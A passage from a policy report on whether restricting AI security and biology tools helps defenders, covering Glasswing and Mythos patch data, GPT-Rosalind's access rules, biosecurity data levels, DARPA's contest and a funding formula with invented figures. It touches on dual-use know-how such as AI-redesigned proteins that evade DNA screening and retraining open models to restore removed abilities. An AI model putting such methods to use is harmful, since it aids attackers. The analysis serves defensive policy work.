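If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk expects a delay, because most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September were developed before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

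The data are also consistent with a moderate rise in attacks. They rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but only among flaws published by the end of May, before the largest increase in disclosures. The comparison with Chinese firms covers a longer period, but it includes only eight flaws at those firms that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore considers the fall in the exploited share suggestive but not established.

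### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Vendors did not get slower at fixing the flaws that Mosk could track. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at Glasswing firms relative to other vendors. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws. But these measures cover only flaws already fixed and disclosed, so they exclude any backlog.

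The backlog was probably large. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, of any severity, across the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different firms, but the gap suggests most of the serious flaws were still waiting for a fix or publication.

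Mozilla quickly fixed the flaws it found with Mythos in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports 271 such flaws fixed in Firefox 150, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

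Mythos accounts for only part of the increase. Before getting it, Mozilla had built a system that used AI models to search many files at once, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates. With this system and other methods, the company had already raised its monthly fixes to between 60 and 70 in February and March. A project without access to a restricted model could build a similar system around a public one. Mozilla also found that an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked many of the models' attempts to break out of the browser's protected area, so some defensive work is useful even when it doesn't find individual flaws.

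Open-source projects that rely on volunteers have had more difficulty. In a May update, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write patches. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) posted the company's running totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for 2 November.

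| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled. Many more possible flaws had not reached maintainers, because outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 that Anthropic's models had flagged. The firms judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this review, so some of the flaws counted as unpatched may be false alarms.

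In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had explained the low number partly by saying that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had only just begun. That explanation no longer holds for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them in more than five months. Anthropic's count of patches may be too low, because it does not always hear about them.

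In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the figures in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. These findings do not undermine the case that Mythos finds real flaws, but counts based on the model's own severity ratings look too high.

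Organisations patched flaws faster when they could fix their own code. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, business customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as Anthropic's open-source effort had recorded by November, even though that effort used Mythos. Anthropic says this is largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated process. For open-source projects, a funder may achieve more by paying people to check reports and write patches than by getting the projects a better model.

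### Organisations that install patches late

Patches protect only the people who install them, and Mosk's data don't cover installation. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a paper written in 2025, explains why many organisations might benefit little. It concerns "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. It cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

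Like Withers, the paper argues that such organisations have been protected because attacks require human work, and that AI could remove this protection. AI could also help attackers develop exploits sooner, so an organisation that caught up with today's best defenders might still be too slow. The paper also predicts that many companies will spend more on defence only after an attack has damaged them.

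Glasswing could even add to these organisations' work. The average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month before access and 116 afterwards, although one update can fix many flaws. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites a joint report in which three security groups say organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

Mosk's study found a steady number of exploited flaws, but this doesn't show whether trailing-edge organisations are in more danger, because attackers can use a single flaw against one company or thousands. To test the paper's prediction, researchers would need to know how many organisations were attacked and how quickly each had installed its patches.

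### Restriction compared with general release

Mosk compares firms that had Mythos with firms that did not. A developer releasing a model chooses instead between giving it to selected defenders and giving it to everyone. If Anthropic had released Mythos publicly in April, the Glasswing firms would still have had it, and might have found just as many flaws. Other companies and independent researchers could have used it too, but so could attackers.

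If other defenders would have benefited as much as the Glasswing firms in the study, restriction left many flaws in their software undiscovered. Mosk notes that attackers exploit flaws in routers and cameras from excluded firms such as Tenda and TOTOLINK to build large networks of infected devices. Criminals can use these networks to attack targets anywhere, so keeping a Chinese firm from fixing its routers may also harm people in other countries.

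Estimating what attackers would have done with Mythos is much harder. A few people used the model without permission during the study, but attackers generally did not have it. Their failure to exploit the additional flaws is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved after a public release. With Mythos, they might have turned more of the published flaws into exploits, or found new flaws in software that no Glasswing member was checking.

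Later data could show whether attackers exploit more newly published flaws once they have a model comparable to Mythos, which is the danger that the restriction was meant to delay. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model with abilities close to those of Mythos, became public in August, so researchers could compare how often attackers exploited flaws published before and after that date. This comparison would not show what would have happened if Mythos had been released publicly in April, because by August the Glasswing firms had spent several months fixing their software.

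## Whether access limits work in biology

Glasswing's members could use a lead of a few months because a software maker can fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to users over the internet. Protecting people from a new pathogen usually means designing a drug or vaccine, testing it on volunteers, manufacturing it and delivering it to clinics, which takes months at best and often years. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola in 2007, but it still has no licensed vaccine, according to R&D World. The World Health Organization declared an outbreak of the strain in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an emergency in May 2026.

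### Slower defenders and slower attackers

A head start helps less when defenders are slow. In the invented example from "Keeping model weights closed, and how soon substitutes arrive", a software vendor needs five months on average to protect its customers, and a one-year head start gives it a 69% chance of doing so before criminals find a substitute. A vaccine maker that needs two years on average would have a 26% chance with the same head start, and a longer one could not raise that above one in three.

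A leak could also do more harm in biology, because nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading from person to person, whereas a software maker can patch a flaw that attackers have begun to exploit. A funder may therefore accept only a very small chance of a leak. At the illustrative rate from "How restricted tools have leaked", a programme could admit only two organisations if it had to keep the yearly chance of any leak to 1%. A programme of 50 could meet that limit only if each member were about 25 times less likely to leak.

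Biology also slows attackers down, because a person with a design for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas an exploit is ready to use once written. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on how much AI helps. In a randomised study of 153 people, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks relevant to virology. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

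Those models are now out of date, and some researchers think the practical barrier was never as high as others assume. Laboratory robots may lower it further. Still, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on the subject, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A thief could therefore do less at first with a stolen biological tool than with a stolen flaw-finding tool, although the worst possible outcome of a biological theft would be far more severe.

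Some biological defences can be updated almost as quickly as software. Companies that make custom DNA check each order against known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this screening often missed them. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised screening methods detected substantially more of the redesigned proteins. Other defences don't depend on predicting the pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reducing transmission indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Better ventilation is of little use to an attacker, so a project to improve it needs no access limits.

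### GPT-Rosalind and its biodefence programme

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a language model for research in biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. It trained a later version from its general model GPT-5.5, and *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes that version as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology. At first, only approved institutions in a research preview could use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) announced the end of the preview on 11 September, and eligible organisations worldwide can now get access.

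OpenAI's *Request access*, the form it used during the preview, sets out three principles. The first is beneficial use, which means legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The second is good governance, for which an organisation needs a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The third is security, under which only staff with an approved need may use the model, and the organisation must remove their access promptly when circumstances change. Whoever submits the form must also pass a government ID check.

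These rules require closer scrutiny of how an institution supervises its staff than Anthropic's Defense Access does. That makes sense in biology, where an insider may already have the skills and laboratory that an outsider lacks. The rules also exclude researchers who work alone.

In May, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected teams free use of the model. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, universities, charities, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies may apply. Their projects can involve modelling epidemics, watching for new pathogens, developing vaccines and drugs, or slowing transmission by other means. Applicants explain why AI would help, what success would look like and how they would work responsibly. OpenAI gives rejected applicants no detailed feedback, but they can revise and resubmit their proposals.

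OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names the first partners, some in the sponsored programme and others in a parallel scheme for governments and their allies.

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, which could catch dangerous designs that resemble nothing on a list.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is using AI to choose and evaluate possible treatments.
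- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add the model to a system for screening altered enzymes.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is using it to speed up work on vaccines, including for the Ebola outbreak.

OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access, and it excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. Its June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes to judge the work by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective treatments. The plan and the launch announcement describe intentions and early uses but report no such outcomes. Results will also be harder to measure than Glasswing's. Mosk could compare firms after six months because they publish their software flaws, but progress against pandemics has no similar monthly record.

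OpenAI restricts access to the model but wants what teams make with it to spread. It asks that projects "be licensed or distributed for maximal public benefit and sharing", and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. This is similar to output-only release, except that outside teams operate the model and decide what to publish. The safety of this arrangement depends on what the teams make, since an attacker can learn much less from an open epidemic model than from an open screening tool.

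Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security charity Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggest that ordinary safeguards also often block beneficial work by honest biologists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower limit. It divides 542 test questions into three groups. Models would answer the 144 harmless questions for everyone and the 149 on dual-use research for verified scientists. The other 249 concern information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and models would answer them only for biosecurity specialists who had passed further checks and were testing the safeguards.

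### Why specialised models need outside controls

GPT-Rosalind takes requests in ordinary language, so OpenAI can train it to refuse some of them. Many biological models don't take requests in this form. Evo 2, for example, is a genomic model that takes part of a DNA sequence and generates what comes next. The input doesn't state a purpose, and Chan and colleagues point out that such a model doesn't represent intent and cannot refuse.

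Even a language model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were in a test cited by Chan and colleagues. Developers therefore need other controls for a biological model. They can leave dangerous data out of its training, decide who may use it, and check its outputs before anyone receives them.

Leaving data out of a model's training works only partly once the weights are public. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers then trained the open model further on 110 human viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. Developers can also try to make public weights harder to retrain in this way. In one test, such a safeguard hindered standard retraining methods, but a more informed attack recovered some of the restricted abilities.

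A hosted service can keep its controls in place, but AI agents may weaken the limits on specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open software. An attacker without access to the tool could then use a general agent instead.

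### How much is already open

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, 61.5% of those were fully open source, and only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard. These figures suggest that many biological tools are already beyond control. The underlying studies broadly support the figures, but each figure needs qualification.

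The first two figures come from an index that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of 57 tools as "Red", which is the 23%, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the team chose the 57 from more than 1,100, so the 23% does not describe biological tools in general. The rating counts a tool's availability as well as its dangerous abilities, so being open raises a tool's score. This makes it less surprising that most of the highest-rated tools are open.

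Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the same index had at least one open-source component, and that the tools with more dangerous abilities were no less accessible than the others. Developers do not seem to have been restricting access to the riskier tools.

The 3% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), in which Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. They do not give the number 375, which may come from another version of the database. They also noted that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so the average overstates how exposed those models are.

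A newer count found little improvement. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which only 3.2% had a documented safeguard. The share falls to 1.4% without the leading general language models. These figures do not measure how well the safeguards work.

Only about 23% of the models had open weights, but 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. Most biological models are also small, and Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of good data limits progress more than a shortage of computing power. Someone with the published data and some expertise could therefore rebuild many models whose weights are private. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, so an agreement among a few large AI companies would leave most developers free to publish.

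Guerra draws a similar distinction between companies and universities. Drug and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data private, and she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia. Some academic developers may want an option between publishing their tools and withholding them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, offers one.

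### Controlling the data

If good data is the scarce input, limiting access to it may work better than limiting access to each model. Producing data on how viruses behave takes laboratories and specialists, whereas computing power and code are easy to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which grade data by what an AI model could learn from it.

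| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
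| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening and the strictest controls |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data and run it on isolated computers, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY uses this approach for health records in England. For dangerous biological data, reviewers would also check the results for harmful sequences and laboratory instructions, and scientists could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A dishonest user could still misuse an account but would find it much harder to take out a copy of the data.

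The proposal also includes protections for researchers that the AI companies' vetting schemes lack. An independent board would set the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

The levels would apply only to new data, so virus sequences that are already public would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do to learn the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if this approach worked well enough. Research environments have proved practical for health records but not yet for training large AI models, and the secure computing would be expensive. Other countries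 would also need similar rules, or researchers could publish the same data from abroad.

If the scheme worked, it could make open models safer, because an attacker who downloaded a model without dangerous abilities would lack the data needed to add them. A project could then publish its model and restrict only a small part of its data, which would exclude far fewer defenders than closing the model would.

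### What each output would teach an attacker

Biological outputs differ as much as software patches and exploits do in how much they help an attacker.

| Output | What an attacker could learn | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance alert | That someone has detected an outbreak, and roughly how quickly | Health services and the public |
| Vaccine candidate | Which part of the pathogen the vaccine targets | Researchers, manufacturers and regulators |
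| Forecast of immune escape | Which changes might help a virus evade existing immunity | Vaccine makers and public-health laboratories |
| Screening rule | What the screen catches, and therefore what it may miss | The companies that run the screening |

An alert is the easiest of these to share, and keeping it secret would defeat its purpose. A detailed map of what a surveillance network cannot detect would be more sensitive. A finished vaccine design reveals something about the pathogen, but it is much less useful to an attacker than the measurements behind it, which may show how a virus could escape the vaccine. A developer could publish the design and keep those measurements in a research environment.

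Screening rules need tighter control because an attacker with a copy of them could test designs in private until one passed. Customers need only a decision on their order. SecureDNA screens orders against a database of hazards without revealing the customer's sequence or the database. Like the operator of a malware detector, its operator still has to watch for customers who submit many slight variations of a design.

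The access criterion is therefore strongest for unpublished information, such as new measurements of dangerous viruses and the contents of a screening database. It is also useful for a hosted model like GPT-Rosalind, as long as attackers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. It achieves little for a new protein-design tool if anyone can download a similar one or rebuild it from public data, because the restriction would mainly inconvenience honest researchers. It is still unknown how much danger each additional open tool creates. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether such tools add to what an attacker could learn from published sequences and search engines.

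Where the tools are already open, defenders can still control the step from a design to physical DNA. Someone who designs a sequence on a private computer usually has to order the DNA from a company, which can check the customer and the sequence. Desktop machines that make DNA let users avoid this check unless the manufacturers build in screening.

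## Turning the access criterion into a funding decision

Funders of defensive AI usually announce what they want built and who may apply. They say much less about who may use the results.

### What funders ask for now

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million, offered in increments of $10,000. It wanted tools that would sort incidents, find flaws in source code and patch them automatically, and it excluded "offensive-security projects". This exclusion is hard to apply because it depends on a project's purpose. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists among the grantees an MIT group that was automating red-team decisions and exploring how AI agents perform in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems. Such research helps defenders, but attackers could use the same agents.

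The programme's only stated preference about release is for openness. OpenAI asked for projects whose makers would share them for "maximal public benefit", the same wording it later used for Rosalind Biodefense. An applicant who planned to restrict a flaw-finding tool to vetted users would have had to explain why that served the public better than open release.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger commitment, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its restricted security models, training and technical support. American operators of essential services come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The application form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, is open to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers,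 and states that applying does not guarantee access to a model. Of the funding described here, this comes closest to the access criterion, although the limit comes from OpenAI's vetting for its own product rather than from a rule about which projects deserve money.

The OpenAI Foundation, a separate grant-maker, chooses what to fund by subject and need. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. In cybersecurity, it expects to concentrate on organisations that cannot afford to keep up. In biology, it gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, a choice that avoids much of the access problem.

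Anthropic set up its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund to pay for three kinds of open-source work: patching live flaws, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund began with a few large pilot grants. The announcement includes no condition on who may use the tools that recipients build.

Two independent funders also leave the question open in their calls. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites proposals for dual-use AI tools that find flaws and automate red-teaming, and favours decentralised infrastructure that prevents "unhealthy concentration of control". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026 and accepted applications from anyone. Its announcement doesn't mention limiting access to the work it funds.

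None of these funders states the access criterion as a rule in its published call. Reviewers may still apply it privately, in which case applicants cannot plan for it.

### DARPA's opposite choice

The US defence agency DARPA made open access a written condition of its AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, and seven reached the final.

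DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required any team that accepted a $2 million semifinal prize and a place in the final to release its semifinal and final systems under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the final. This requirement covered any AI models made for the contest, but not earlier intellectual property or commercial products on which a system relied. Teams also had to give DARPA all the code and files needed to build and run their systems, and DARPA could publish a system itself if the team failed to do so.

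The exemption for commercial products kept part of the capability closed. The finalists relied on language models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so DARPA opened the software around the models while the companies kept control of the models. An attacker can avoid that control by connecting the software to an open-weight model, though the model's abilities will limit how well the system works.

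DARPA's main reason for openness was the shortage of people who can secure software. AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals, quotes the programme manager, Andrew Carney, as saying that some critical projects have one maintainer, who works unpaid alongside a normal job. Users are short of staff too. An ARPA-H official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*) that health organisations take an average of 491 days to patch software. CyberScoop reported that Carney also hoped developers would run the systems while writing code and outsiders would improve them.

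The final took place in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semifinal a year earlier. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11.

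Running a finished system cost about $152 per task on average, but DARPA had planned $29.5 million in prizes to get the systems built. The organisers also supplied the small test programs that feed inputs to the software, which users of many real projects would first have to write themselves.

DARPA used the scoring as well as the licence to favour defence. It announced before the final that a patch would earn three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed. Late submissions earned less. A grant-maker can copy the idea by paying for tested patches instead of reported flaws. However, the scoring penalised mistakes lightly. A team with half its submissions correct on a challenge lost about 6% of its score there, but a maintainer who received the same mixture would lose hours checking it.

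### What defenders did with the released systems

All seven teams published their systems, but more than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis, the winning system, needed over 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. The finding slightly overstates the problem for the other teams, because three had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

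Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a shared framework that runs such systems on one computer. Moving three of Atlantis's flaw-finding parts to it took just over eight days of work. The team then used them to search eight open-source projects for up to a day each, with a $50 limit on language-model use, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. A modest grant for maintenance can therefore make an open tool usable when the much larger grant that funded it did not.

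Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives later results.

| System | Flaws found after the contest | Response by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug's system | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

Maintainers had patched 58% of FuzzingBrain's finds, compared with 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic sent about 80 times as many reports, which may explain much of the difference. Specialists reproduced each real flaw found during the contest before any maintainer heard about it.

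People still need to check AI-written patches. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 such patches by hand and judged 20% to 40% wrong, although they had passed every automated test. A grant that pays for each patch that passes such tests will pay for many bad ones.

The contest is good evidence that a funder can enforce openness and that released systems can find real flaws. It is weaker evidence that openness spreads those benefits, because the original teams made most of the later discoveries. Nobody appears to have measured what attackers did with the code. The systems also date from 2025, when the available models were much worse at writing exploits, so even if DARPA's choice was right for them, it could be wrong for a tool as capable as Mythos.

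### Estimating a project's net value

To compare an open project with a restricted one, a funder can put the gains and losses into a simple estimate:

*N* = *V* × *S* × *H* − *P* × *A* − *E*

- ***V* is the defensive value per month.** This is the harm the tool would prevent each month if every important defender used it. A project can count fixes and hours saved, but someone has to judge how much harm each fix prevents.
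- ***S* is the share of important defenders reached.** It is the easiest term to measure. The funder lists these defenders before making the grant, gives more weight to those on whom many people depend, and later counts how many use the tool or install its patches.
- ***H* is the expected head start in months.** For a restricted tool, the expected-length formula in "When a head start helps defenders" gives an estimate from the rates of leaks and substitutes. An open tool gives no head start, but entering zero would treat all its defensive use as worthless. For an open tool, *H* is instead the time until defenders could have got an equivalent elsewhere.
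- ***P* is the probability that attackers get the tool during that time.** It is 100% for an open tool. For a restricted one, known leaks give only a minimum.
- ***A* is the added harm.** This is what attackers would do with the tool beyond what they could do with those they can already get. Testers can compare its performance with that of public tools, but converting the difference into harm takes judgement.
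- ***E* is the loss to excluded defenders.** *S* already accounts for the protection they miss. *E* covers only new harm, such as attackers turning to them because others have become harder targets. Interviews with rejected applicants could give a rough figure.

Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* suggests ways to improve two of these estimates. For *V*, he proposes randomised trials in which expert defenders work with and without a tool. He also wants developers to confirm that defenders need the tool and let them try prototypes early. For *A*, he borrows two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND: how long would a rival state need to weaponise the technology after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s need? A funder should keep the two answers separate.

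The estimate has some known faults. It counts a leak twice, once as harm and once as a shorter head start, so it slightly undervalues restricted tools. It leaves out the size of the grant, so a funder should divide *N* by that amount before comparing projects. It also averages over outcomes, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe. For a biological tool, a funder might reject any project whose *P* exceeds a fixed limit, however high its *N*.

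### Four projects compared

Suppose a funder is considering four projects. The first would publish the weights of a model that finds software flaws. The second would give the same model only to vetted maintainers, through a hosted service. The third would keep the model within a small team that sends out tested patches. The fourth would publish a detector that spots network intruders but is of little use to attackers. The figures below are invented, and harm is in millions of dollars.

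| | Open flaw finder | Vetted maintainers only | Patching service | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V*, value per month | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| *S*, share reached | 60% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| *H*, months | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| *P*, chance attackers get it | 100% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| *A*, added harm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| *E*, loss to excluded defenders | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ***N*, net value** | **6** | **11** | **20** | **18.2** |

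The open flaw finder prevents $36 million of harm, the most of the four, but ranks last because attackers use it too. The patching service reaches more defenders than the vetted programme because a busy maintainer can apply a finished patch without learning to run a scanner. The gap between the service and the detector is too small to be meaningful.

The ranking depends most on the added harm, *A*, which is also the hardest term to measure. The next table changes only *A* for the three projects that use the flaw finder.

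| Added harm from the flaw finder | Open flaw finder | Vetted maintainers only | Patching service | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **26** | 13 | 21 | 18.2 |
| 30 | 6 | 11 | **20** | 18.2 |
| 100 | −64 | 4 | 16.5 | **18.2** |

The open version overtakes the vetted one when *A* falls below about 24 and becomes the best of the four below about 15. This could happen if attackers already had a tool nearly as good while most defenders did not. The restricted projects would then also have a shorter head start, so the open version would lead by more than the table shows. If defenders could get that tool just as easily, all three flaw-finding projects would lose most of their value, and the detector would be the best choice. If a shared model leaves defenders no better off, as Landolt and colleagues found, *A* would be about 36 here and the open version would be worth nothing.

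Reach can also change the ranking. Open release would be better than the vetted programme if the programme reached fewer than 20% of important defenders instead of 30%. If the patching service's patches protected fewer than about 24% of them, the service would rank below the vetted programme. That is a realistic risk because volunteers have been slow to deal with Anthropic's reports, although the same delay would also hurt the other two flaw-finding projects.

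The leak probability matters less in this example. It would have to rise from 10% to 27% before the vetted programme became worse than open release. So an applicant has left out the more important part of its case if it describes its security at length but cannot say what attackers already have or which defenders it will reach.

### Conditions that make a limit credible

The vetted project earns its score only if the developer keeps the limit in place. DARPA could easily enforce the opposite condition, that teams publish their code, because it held the code and could publish it if a team refused. A funder can't undo the release of weights, so an agreement to restrict a tool has to prevent a breach or reveal the risk of one early. Six conditions would help it do so.

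- **Custody of weights.** The agreement names everyone who may hold a copy and where. Users get a hosted service, not a file. Making any new copy requires approval from two people, at least one of them outside the company's sales side.
- **Security standards.** The developer meets a named standard by a fixed date, before it admits anyone. The standard also binds contractors, since the known Mythos leak came through one.
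- **Incident reporting.** The developer tells the funder about a suspected leak within a set time, such as 72 hours. It also reports regularly how many applicants it admitted and rejected and how many users it removed for misuse, even if a figure is zero.
- **Audit.** An outside auditor whom the funder has approved inspects the access records and submits a few false applications to see whether they succeed.
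- **Sale or bankruptcy.** The limit binds whoever acquires the tool.
- **A review date.** The developer and funder decide by a fixed day whether to keep, loosen or end the limit.

The condition on sale or bankruptcy needs the most careful drafting. A company that buys the whole developer normally takes on its contracts, but one that buys only the model may not. The agreement should therefore forbid any transfer of the weights to a buyer who has not accepted the access limit in writing. Bankruptcy is harder to guard against. In the United States, a trustee raising money for creditors can often abandon a continuing contract and leave the other party with a claim for damages, which would not restore the limit once someone else has the weights. It may be safer for a separate nonprofit to own the weights and license them to the company, so that less can be sold to pay creditors. The law differs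 between countries, and a funder would need legal advice before relying on either arrangement.

Without a review, an access limit can keep excluding honest users after it has stopped being useful. For a flaw-finding tool, a review after about six months would suit, because open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after four to seven months. The agreement should require an earlier review if a public model passes agreed tests or if there is a leak. If the parties miss the review date, the limit should stay in force, because otherwise a developer could end it by letting the date pass.

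Funders can support these conditions by holding back part of a grant. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a fund that pays each open-source project $6,000 during a training course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and twelve months into the programme. The Foresight Institute may also pay larger grants in stages that depend on progress. A funder of a restricted tool could tie the later payments to a clean audit. This works while the developer needs the money, but withholding $50,000 will not stop a company from accepting a $20 million offer for its model.

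### Commercial pressure to widen access

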